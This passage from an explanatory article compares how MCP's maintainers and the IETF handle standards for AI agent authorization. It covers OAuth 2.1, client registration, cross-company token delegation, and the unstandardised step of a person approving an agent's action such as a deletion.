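| Appeals | To the Core Maintainers, if a group closes a proposal | To the chairs, an area director, the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board |
| Legal force | None by itself | None by itself |

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2020) is still unfinished more than six years after it became a working-group document. But moving faster has drawbacks too. MCP deprecated automatic registration only 16 months after recommending it, so developers who had followed the advice had to plan for a second method. A slower process might not have prevented this, because automatic registration had been an IETF standard since 2015. Its weaknesses became obvious only when large numbers of clients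 began connecting to servers they had never encountered.

The IETF is formally more open. Consumer Reports could submit a draft about approval before deletion without a sponsor, and could appeal if the group mishandled it. It would still need to persuade people to implement the draft, and most people able to do so work for technology companies. Fletcher estimated that following the agent work properly meant taking part in about six working groups, which few consumer organisations could afford.

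A government or large customer can require either a formal standard or a developer-written protocol such as MCP by naming it in a law or contract. A formal standard is easier to name because its text doesn't change after publication, while each MCP release can alter the rules.

### Whether to move the work

The best argument for leaving the work to MCP's maintainers is that they can test a rule in products within months. At the Vienna meeting, Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone had shown how to pass complicated authorization information safely between agents, and suggested waiting for others to produce a working example. Another participant thought that what the proposal called fragmentation might be early experimentation. An IETF standard written too soon could lock in a poor design, or developers could ignore it.

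Delegation across company boundaries is the strongest reason to involve a formal body. A token that names Maria and her agent is much more useful if MCP servers, A2A agents and payment companies all interpret it the same way, and MCP's maintainers can't decide that for the others. Outside review is another reason, since a flaw in a shared login method affects everyone who uses it. Cullen Jennings of Cisco cited the IETF's rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there.

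The most sensible division of work is probably the one already taking shape, in which the IETF would define how clients identify themselves and how tokens record delegation, and MCP would define tool calls and the messages around them. Parecki and Kasselman are in contact with other proposed IETF groups to stop them from designing separate login methods.

This division leaves out the step in which a person approves an agent's action. OAuth 2.1 treats most of the interaction between a user and an authorization server as out of scope, and it has no rule on whether a host asks the user before deleting something. A post on the IETF's blog notes that communication between a person and an agent is often specific to that agent, which makes it hard to standardise. The Vienna proposal explicitly excluded the security of agents' behaviour. If MCP's maintainers keep human approval as a recommendation,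 none of the IETF's current work is likely to make it a requirement.
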